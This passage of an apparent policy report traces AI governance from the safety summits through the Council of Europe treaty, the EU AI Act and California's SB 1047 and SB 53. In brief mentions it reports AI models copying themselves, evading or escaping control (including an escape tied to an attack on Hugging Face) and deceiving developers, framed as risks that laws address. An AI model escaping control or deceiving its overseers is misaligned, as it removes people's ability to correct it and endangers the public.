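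Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

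The low scores are unsurprising because aviation has had decades to develop its methods. A document's score also doesn't show how a company behaves. But the frameworks also fall short of a standard the companies accepted in Seoul, that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most companies said only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who would decide.

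The promise to stop in the extreme case has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is not a neutral judge, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the superintelligence statement that the institute organised. But Stelling and colleagues had already found that commitments in some frameworks weakened between versions without clear justification, which breaks even the undemanding promise to give public reasons for changes.

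Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, argues that companies tend not to keep the commitments in their safety frameworks when they are about to release a product. For example, it says the high cyber capability rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, should have triggered further safeguards under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI disputed the charge.

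The record looks better if publishing a safety framework and pausing are treated as separate norms. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul. The number had roughly quadrupled by the end of 2025, EU and Californian rules now call for such documents, and large Western developers are expected to publish them. The norm of pausing is much weaker. Some companies delete their promise to pause without giving a reason, but those that cite their rivals at least recognise that they owe an explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count as a sign that some norm exists.

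### From safety to action and impact

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. China and India were among the countries that signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry. The United States did not sign. Britain did not sign either, but its government objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

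The statement contained none of the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the emphasis on AI's benefits put the aims of the company commitments in doubt, even though companies were due to meet those commitments by the Paris summit. Civil society had more opportunities to take part than at Bletchley, including public consultations beforehand and many side events. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that many participants nevertheless found the summit closer to a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

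Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission was mainly to help industry and resist foreign regulation, though it still included testing for cyber and biological risks. Both governments kept some of the work on severe risks but dropped the word "safety", which had linked that work to the concerns of rights groups.

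India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and built it around the slogan "people, planet and progress". In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi describes the resulting New Delhi Declaration as a non-binding agreement on inclusive, human-centred AI. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it. Developers again made voluntary commitments, but these covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing how well models work in more languages. India opened much of the event to the public, and nonprofits and universities ran sessions alongside companies. As at the earlier summits, governments settled the declaration among themselves.

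### Why the theme changed

Changes of government, the most obvious explanation, account well for the American break with safety but not for the summits' change of theme. President Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, while President Trump's refused to sign in Paris and renamed the American AI safety institute. But the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", before the British election that July and Trump's victory in November. France had the same president at Bletchley and in Paris. The Trump administration also endorsed the text in New Delhi, so it was willing to sign a summit declaration if the wording was acceptable.

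Industrial competition explains the French choice better. CSIS noted in 2023 that France had a potential world leader in Mistral, and that its national strategy combined public money for AI firms with support for open models. In Paris, President Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in AI in France. A host seeking such investment has good reason to talk about action. Britain, too, had published a plan in January 2025 to attract AI companies and data centres. This explanation has a weakness, because governments were already competing in 2023, when they agreed to talk about safety. By 2025, the expected profits from AI had probably grown more than the rivalry had.

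The third explanation is that safety was never the main concern of lower-income countries. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. He notes that India, as summit host, emphasised AI's impact and sharing its benefits among nations. A country with no frontier developer can't apply a threshold for dangerous models, but it can benefit from cheap computing power and models that work in its languages.

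This explains much of the New Delhi summit, and India's role as co-chair may have influenced the one in Paris. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both the Bletchley declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, so this doesn't mean they rejected safety. They also wanted a share of the benefits, and a summit could have given them that without dropping the work on thresholds. Competition among richer countries seems to have started the change, and the new American government then made a return to safety much harder.

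Whether the change did harm depends partly on the summits' purpose. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, argues that the widening agenda diluted attention and led to shallow discussion, and proposes specialised groups alongside the broad meetings. Chesterman gives a reason to be patient, which is that human rights norms also began with commitments that many states accepted because they were easy to meet, and became stricter later.

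Floridi doubts that this will happen with AI. He distinguishes non-binding rules that prepare the way for law from those that merely replace it, and suggests four signs of the first kind: a review date or mechanism, an explicit plan for a binding text, duties for named actors, and monitoring or reporting. He judges the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts to be mostly of the second kind, and argues that each urgent declaration without consequences makes the next less credible. The companies' Seoul commitments do better on his test than the declarations, since they gave named companies duties, a deadline and a reporting requirement, and lacked only the plan for a binding text. They are also the only product of the summits that clearly fed into law.

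### Red lines and the United Nations

The summits had produced no thresholds, so campaigners took the demand to the United Nations. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipina journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit everywhere, with strong enforcement. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, signed as individuals.

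A treaty of this kind would give the risk frame the legal basis it lacks, but the call does not supply the text. It warns of engineered pandemics, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so people who hold any of the three frames can support it. It leaves governments to decide where the lines should be, though its organisers offered examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and prohibiting systems that copy themselves without human approval. They wanted the agreement to build on existing treaties and on the companies' voluntary commitments, which would have made the Seoul promises binding.

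The American government rejected the approach within days. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to impose central control over AI. The Council of Europe had opened a binding AI convention for signature a year earlier, but it covered human rights, democracy and the rule of law and did not list prohibited capabilities.

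In August 2025, a month before Ressa's announcement, the General Assembly had unanimously created two bodies that might have taken up the proposal, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither has the power to make rules. The panel's forty experts must produce reports that are relevant to policy but prescribe nothing, so they can report that a capability is dangerous but cannot recommend a ban. Military AI is outside their remit. The Dialogue brings governments and others together to exchange views, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. Despite these limits, the United States voted against the panel's proposed membership in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay, while 117 states voted in favour.

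Neither body had turned the call into a rule when Chesterman assessed the UN's work later in 2026. He wrote that the panel first met in July and that the main gap in global governance was still the lack of red lines, especially for AI that humans could not control or contain. He also doubts that states can simply pass their norms on to companies. In the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, states committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

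The panel could still help by establishing which dangers are real, since governments that distrust one another's experts may accept its findings. But this process would be slow. Floridi points out that nuclear governance took decades to consolidate after 1945, under pressure from repeated crises over the spread of weapons, whereas AI capabilities change within months or years.

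## The rights frame in European law

In September 2024, a year before Ressa's call for red lines, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a body of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that runs the European Court of Human Rights. Its members had long ago promised to protect privacy, fair trials and equal treatment, so supporters of the treaty could point to legal duties that governments already accepted.

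### A treaty without new rights

The Framework Convention on AI requires its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies existing human rights and obligations to AI, and the Council of Europe (2024) explains in its official commentary that the treaty does not aim to "create new human rights or human rights obligations".

Relying on existing law made the treaty easier to defend, because a government that objected had to explain why software should be allowed to make a decision that would be unlawful if an official made it. But it also let governments do very little. Under the treaty, they are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the commentary, laws they already have may be enough. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons similarly argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

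The convention's vagueness was partly deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a feasibility study of December 2020, which compared an ordinary convention that gave individuals specific rights with a framework convention of broad principles. According to the study, a framework convention had three advantages: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, it would avoid rigid duties that might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join it.

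### The closed drafting group

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and the European Commission represented the EU. Sixty-eight civil society and industry bodies took part as observers. Civil society groups had already attended every meeting of the preparatory expert committee for two years, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

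In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should sit in the group that drafted it. The committee took no formal decision, but its minutes recorded the proposal as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* relays a Euractiv report that the Americans wanted to keep countries' positions private and had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature.

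Observers protested by email. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* quotes their complaint that the decision broke with the Council's own standards on public participation and with its practice in updating its data protection treaty. They raised the matter again at the January 2023 meeting, but the chair refused to let them in. He argued that delegates needed to be able to take a position without being quoted in public.

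Most accounts blame the United States, but ICC, a business federation that attended the January meeting, describes the responsibility as shared. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that Slovenia and Austria spoke in favour of outside expertise, which raised the possibility of reversing the decision. Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and the other countries all agreed. Observers could still comment in writing on each section and discuss it in the full meetings.

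The exclusion mattered because a closed group decided the wording, and when a treaty restates accepted principles, most of the negotiation is over wording. It also kept observers from knowing which government had asked for a change. Stoyanova requested the negotiating papers in 2025, and the secretariat told her they were not public.

### Companies and national security

The first public drafts covered AI "regardless of whether" public or private actors were responsible for it. They also gave the people affected specific rights, including access to records, human review, and notice that they were dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft dropped most of these rights and the direct rules for private actors.

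A Euractiv report from that June, reposted as *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, described an American-led push to leave out private companies and said this might make the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on". Britain had not asked for the treaty to cover private companies in its early comments either, although several other delegations had.

In the final text, the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the commentary says can include voluntary ones. Each government must declare its choice. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on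 AI* (2024) objects that the unclear wording on private companies, which do much of the work in AI, makes the law less predictable.

Campaigners also lost on national security. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reproduces a July 2023 statement in which they asked for a treaty without blanket exemptions for security or defence. They also asked for compulsory public impact assessments, criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and independent oversight. The final text does not require governments to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although other human rights treaties still bind them there. Campaigners probably could not have won on defence, because the Council's founding statute puts it outside the organisation's remit. On bans, the treaty only requires governments to consider whether any are needed.

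The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* reports that PACE proposed a narrower security exemption and a power to ban some uses, and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when ratifying it.

### Signed, but not in force

The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty on the first day, and by June 2026 it had 21 signatories. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one ratification, deposited by the EU on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's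 *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so it does not count towards the required three members, and the total is still zero. No EU country has signed separately. The three will presumably have to come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests why governments are slow to ratify the treaty. The delay is partly ordinary parliamentary procedure. But once the treaty enters into force, its parties would also meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, and some governments may not want that while their competitors accept nothing similar. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding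 in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing still has some legal effect, since a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

The concessions therefore secured the United States' signature, but two years later it had not ratified the treaty. Nobody can know whether a stricter text would have done better. It would probably have had fewer signatories, but the EU, the only party to ratify, has chosen to apply the principles to companies anyway.

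### Product safety and rights in the AI Act

The EU could ratify the Council of Europe's treaty first because it already had a detailed law, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates a longer list of "high-risk" ones. It also covers companies directly, which the treaty does not.

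Most of the AI Act's procedures come from EU product-safety law, which also covers lifts and toys. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test it and declare that it conforms to the Act before putting the CE mark on it. Technical standards fill in the details, and a maker that follows them is presumed to comply. Market surveillance authorities can order an unsafe system off the market.

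Rights enter the law mainly through its list of high-risk systems, which includes software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses asylum claims. Each of these systems can violate a right, though none would injure anyone in the way a faulty lift does.

Combining the frames gave the coalition behind the Act inspectors and penalties that human rights treaties lack. But the frames fit together awkwardly. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable should bear, but whether a hiring system treats women unfairly depends on context and justification, which courts usually weigh case by case. Stoyanova notes that other scholars have questioned using methods designed for health and safety to protect fundamental rights.

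### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal put most duties on the maker of a system and few on the organisation using it. That November, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and more than a hundred other organisations asked for a rule that an organisation must assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights, and publish the result, before deploying it. They argued that a maker cannot foresee what a system will do in a particular welfare office. More than a hundred academics made a similar appeal in September 2023, while negotiators were settling the final text.

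The European Parliament adopted the idea of a rights impact assessment in June 2023. The member states' position of December 2022 had not included one, and the two sides compromised in December 2023.

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nearly all organisations using high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
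| People affected | Their representatives should take part, with six weeks to respond | A recital encourages consultation where appropriate |
| If the risks cannot be reduced | The organisation must not use the system | No equivalent rule |
| Who sees the result | The regulator, plus a public summary from public authorities | The regulator, plus a summary in an EU database from most public authorities |

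If a supermarket chain and a city council buy the same software to rank job applicants, the final Act requires an assessment only from the council. Parliament's text would have required one from both.

The loss of the provision in the third row probably matters most. Under Parliament's version, an assessment could have stopped a deployment. Under the final version, an organisation must describe the risks, its human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise, and then notify the regulator. This is still more than the Commission proposed, and it gives journalists and lawyers a document to ask about. But the campaigners had wanted the people affected to have a say, and the Act lets each organisation decide whether to give them one.

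### How "systemic risk" got in

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, so it contained little about models that could be used for almost anything. The Future of Life Institute campaigned from 2021 for the Act to cover such general-purpose models. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru, DAIR and other critics of the industry called for the same thing in a policy brief, two weeks after Gebru and her co-authors had condemned the institute's pause letter. The two camps never formed a coalition. Their demands still overlapped, as Stix and Maas had thought they could, and an exemption for general-purpose models would have defeated both.

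In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly kept binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act by proposing that developers follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The compromise reached that December imposed some transparency duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and further duties on developers of the most capable ones.

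The second group is models with "systemic risk". The phrase came from banking regulation, and the EU had already used it in its 2022 law on large online platforms. In the AI Act, it means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely and harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

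One recital lists examples ranging from discrimination to biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Its wording on control and alignment comes from the Bletchley declaration. A recital explains a law and creates no duties by itself, but people raising a concern that had no legal text behind it in early 2023 could now cite one.

### Writing the code of practice

The Act left it to a code of practice to explain how developers could meet these duties. The Commission's AI Office invited nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society to join four working groups. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. Participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July 2025.

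The developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The workshops had a practical justification, because the chairs needed to know what a developer could test. But a rights group was one of hundreds of commenters, while a developer could explain its difficulties in a much smaller meeting.

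"Systemic risk" had worked as a boundary object, and now somebody had to write down what it covered. The first draft counted large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The third moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. The final code names four that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
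- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each decides for itself whether its model poses any.

Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because the drafts did too little to protect access to reliable information. The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office objected that the third draft made the protection of fundamental rights optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission. The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports the narrower list, because such a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even fairly simple software can discriminate. But the definition also names fundamental rights, which supports the critics.

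This was a setback for the rights groups. They had the older and stronger legal basis, and their campaign had helped to get general-purpose models into the Act, but the risks that became compulsory to assess were mostly those of the risk frame.

The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. About two dozen companies had signed when the Commission published its first list in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on copyright and transparency. Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, refused because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

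### The 2026 Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. That November, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend several digital laws. Its main reason was that the technical standards, which businesses had helped to write, were late, so companies would not know how to comply.

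Just before the Omnibus was proposed, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions, including EDRi, signed a joint letter against it. The Omnibus did much to unite them because it would also have loosened data protection law, which threatened privacy groups, unions worried about monitoring at work, and anti-discrimination groups at the same time. The proposal left the duties on systemic risk largely unchanged, so people concerned mainly with catastrophe had less reason to join.

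The delay went ahead despite the opposition. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The impact assessment is among the postponed duties, so no organisation has yet had to do one.

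Although the same law was meant to lighten regulation, it added a ban, from December 2026, on AI that produces sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban addressed a harm that victims could describe.

### Rights and harm that has not happened

A court that applies human rights law usually needs a person whose rights someone has violated. The European Court of Human Rights hears people who say they are victims of a violation, and it refuses cases brought only in the general interest. If a catastrophe has not happened, there seems to be no victim or violation for the court to consider.

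The right to life also puts positive obligations on governments, meaning duties to act and not merely to refrain from killing. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the Court held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. The Court extended protection beyond identified people in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul two years after experts warned of the danger. It held that a government must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, to protect anyone whose life those activities may endanger.

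The families in *Öneryıldız* had already lost relatives, but rights law can sometimes deal with a harm before it happens. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), criminals had dumped and burned toxic waste near Naples for decades. The Court did not require residents of the affected towns to show that the waste had made each of them ill, and it did not accept scientific uncertainty as an excuse for the government's inaction. Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty itself places positive obligations, including preventive ones, on governments to regulate companies.

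A claim about AI catastrophe would still be much harder to make than the Naples residents' claim. They lived in listed towns beside known dumps, but an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone on earth, so no applicant would stand out from the general public. Experts also disagree about whether the danger is real, let alone immediate.

Climate change is the nearest precedent. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), the Court held that four older women did not qualify as individual victims, but it let their association sue. It found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, in breach of the right to private and family life. It relied on a broad scientific consensus and on targets that governments had set themselves. It also treated climate change as a special case, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it declined to give associations the same standing over pollution. Campaigners on AI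 could cite the Bletchley declaration as evidence that governments know of the danger, but the declaration sets no targets for governments to meet.

Chesterman draws the line in roughly the same place. He thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety if governments make sure it applies, and that new rules are needed for AI beyond human control. In Europe, the product-safety half of the AI Act partly supplies those rules. A developer owes its duties on systemic risk to a regulator, which can act without waiting for a victim. The drawback is that enforcement then depends on the regulator's willingness to act, whereas a person whose rights have been violated can go to court even if the authorities oppose it.

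## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

The European Union could add frontier models to a product-safety law it was already writing. The United States had no equivalent federal law, so Americans who feared an AI catastrophe turned to the states and drafted new legislation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill that covered the same models and much the same dangers. New York and Illinois then based their own laws on SB 53.

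### What the two bills required

Both bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The details in the table come from the final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and an analysis of the second, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
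|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, plus costly modifications of such models | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Any developer of such a model, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Catastrophic harm | "Mass casualties" or, in most cases, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
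| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30 per cent, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
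| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the gravest risks |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ mainly in who sets the standard. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable care", a phrase from negligence law. A court would have looked at the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with its rivals' plans. SB 53 makes large developers write and follow a safety plan, but doesn't set a level of safety that the plan must achieve for the model.

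Suppose a developer tests a model only superficially, and the model then helps someone release a pathogen that kills 200 people. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue over the inadequate tests, even if the developer had run every test in its plan. Under SB 53, a developer that follows a weak plan and describes it honestly has not broken the law, although victims could still sue for ordinary negligence.

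The penalties differ just as much. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first violation that hurt people and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to its main duties.

Wiener and his colleagues also had to decide what counts as a catastrophe. SB 1047 did not give a number for "mass casualties". An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final version lowered it to 50. The damage threshold rose from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in SB 53.

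SB 53 counts these losses only if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The losses must also come from a single incident, so sixty separate fatal poisonings carried out with a model's help would not meet the definition. Wrongful job rejections would not meet it either, however many people they affected. The figures are somewhat arbitrary, as legal thresholds often are, but they make the risk frame specific enough for lawyers to argue over.

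The laws also give campaigners some of the legal backing they had lacked. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but no government could penalise them for breaking that promise. Since January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI was accused of skipping its own safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that February, which would be a violation if true. The company disputes the accusation. But developers can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They also have a reason to write vaguely, because a vague promise is hard to break, and Stelling and colleagues had found plenty of vague wording before the law existed.

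### The fight over SB 1047

Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 before it would support the bill. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that the August 2024 amendments replaced a planned new regulator with a board inside an existing agency and exempted researchers who spent less than $10 million modifying an open model. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to a news report reposted by techyes.

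The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, among the other supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some Republicans supported it too. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* quotes one, Assemblymember Devon Mathis, who worried about power grids and water systems and thought it was time for Big Tech to play by "some kind of a rule".

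OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. So did the start-up incubator Y Combinator and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, according to LAist. Opponents argued that compliance costs would hurt start-ups and that fear of liability would stop companies from releasing open models. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists to work on the bill. Several senior Democrats in Congress also wanted to stop it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition of business groups sent to legislators, argued for a national approach and claimed that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

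In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it wrong to impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions without considering where people used it.

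These reasons do not explain why Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the first bill's computing threshold and added a revenue threshold that excuses still more developers from the main duties. The Chamber and its allies pointed this out in 2025, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a smaller company with a powerful model. Newsom more likely changed his mind because of the duties and penalties, which had changed far more than the scope.

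### What changed by 2025

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published it in June 2025 and recommended transparency about risks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn these recommendations into law.

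The report probably made SB 53 easier to sign, since one of its lead experts had opposed the earlier bill. But legislators removed the audits even though the working group had stressed independent evaluation, and they used a threshold based on company size, which the group had warned against.

Whistleblower protection cannot explain the change either, because SB 1047 had offered it to more people. The move from liability to disclosure explains more. Anthropic had supported SB 1047 only cautiously, but it praised the second bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The Chamber had called SB 1047 beyond repair, but it now thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and said it would drop its opposition if he amended the bill further. Its requests included giving companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

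More than fifty organisations registered in support of SB 53, including:

- AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research
- the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and an ironworkers' council
- children's groups such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction
- privacy groups such as Oakland Privacy
- the University of California and its Center for Human-Compatible AI

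Most of these groups do not campaign on catastrophe, but the bill had other benefits for several of them. It created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with seats for universities, unions and consumer advocates. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had also co-sponsored SB 1047. Its statement on the veto, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), had presented SB 1047 as a way to hold Big Tech accountable. That is an easier cause for a union to join than preventing an AI takeover.

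Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator registered neither support nor opposition. The remaining opposition came from trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill outright, and TechNet, which wanted amendments.

By then, legislators had already made substantial concessions "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. They removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors.

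Legislators also made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone. An escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face might go unreported, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

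Developers may also have feared a stricter law. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company that expected some state to regulate it had good reason to want California's milder text to become the model. This is a guess about motives, but New York did soon adopt much of California's text.

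### The text spreads to New York and Illinois

State Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores, like Wiener, ran for Congress in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments the following March. The table draws on Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* for the original text and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) for the final one. The Illinois details come from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

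| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
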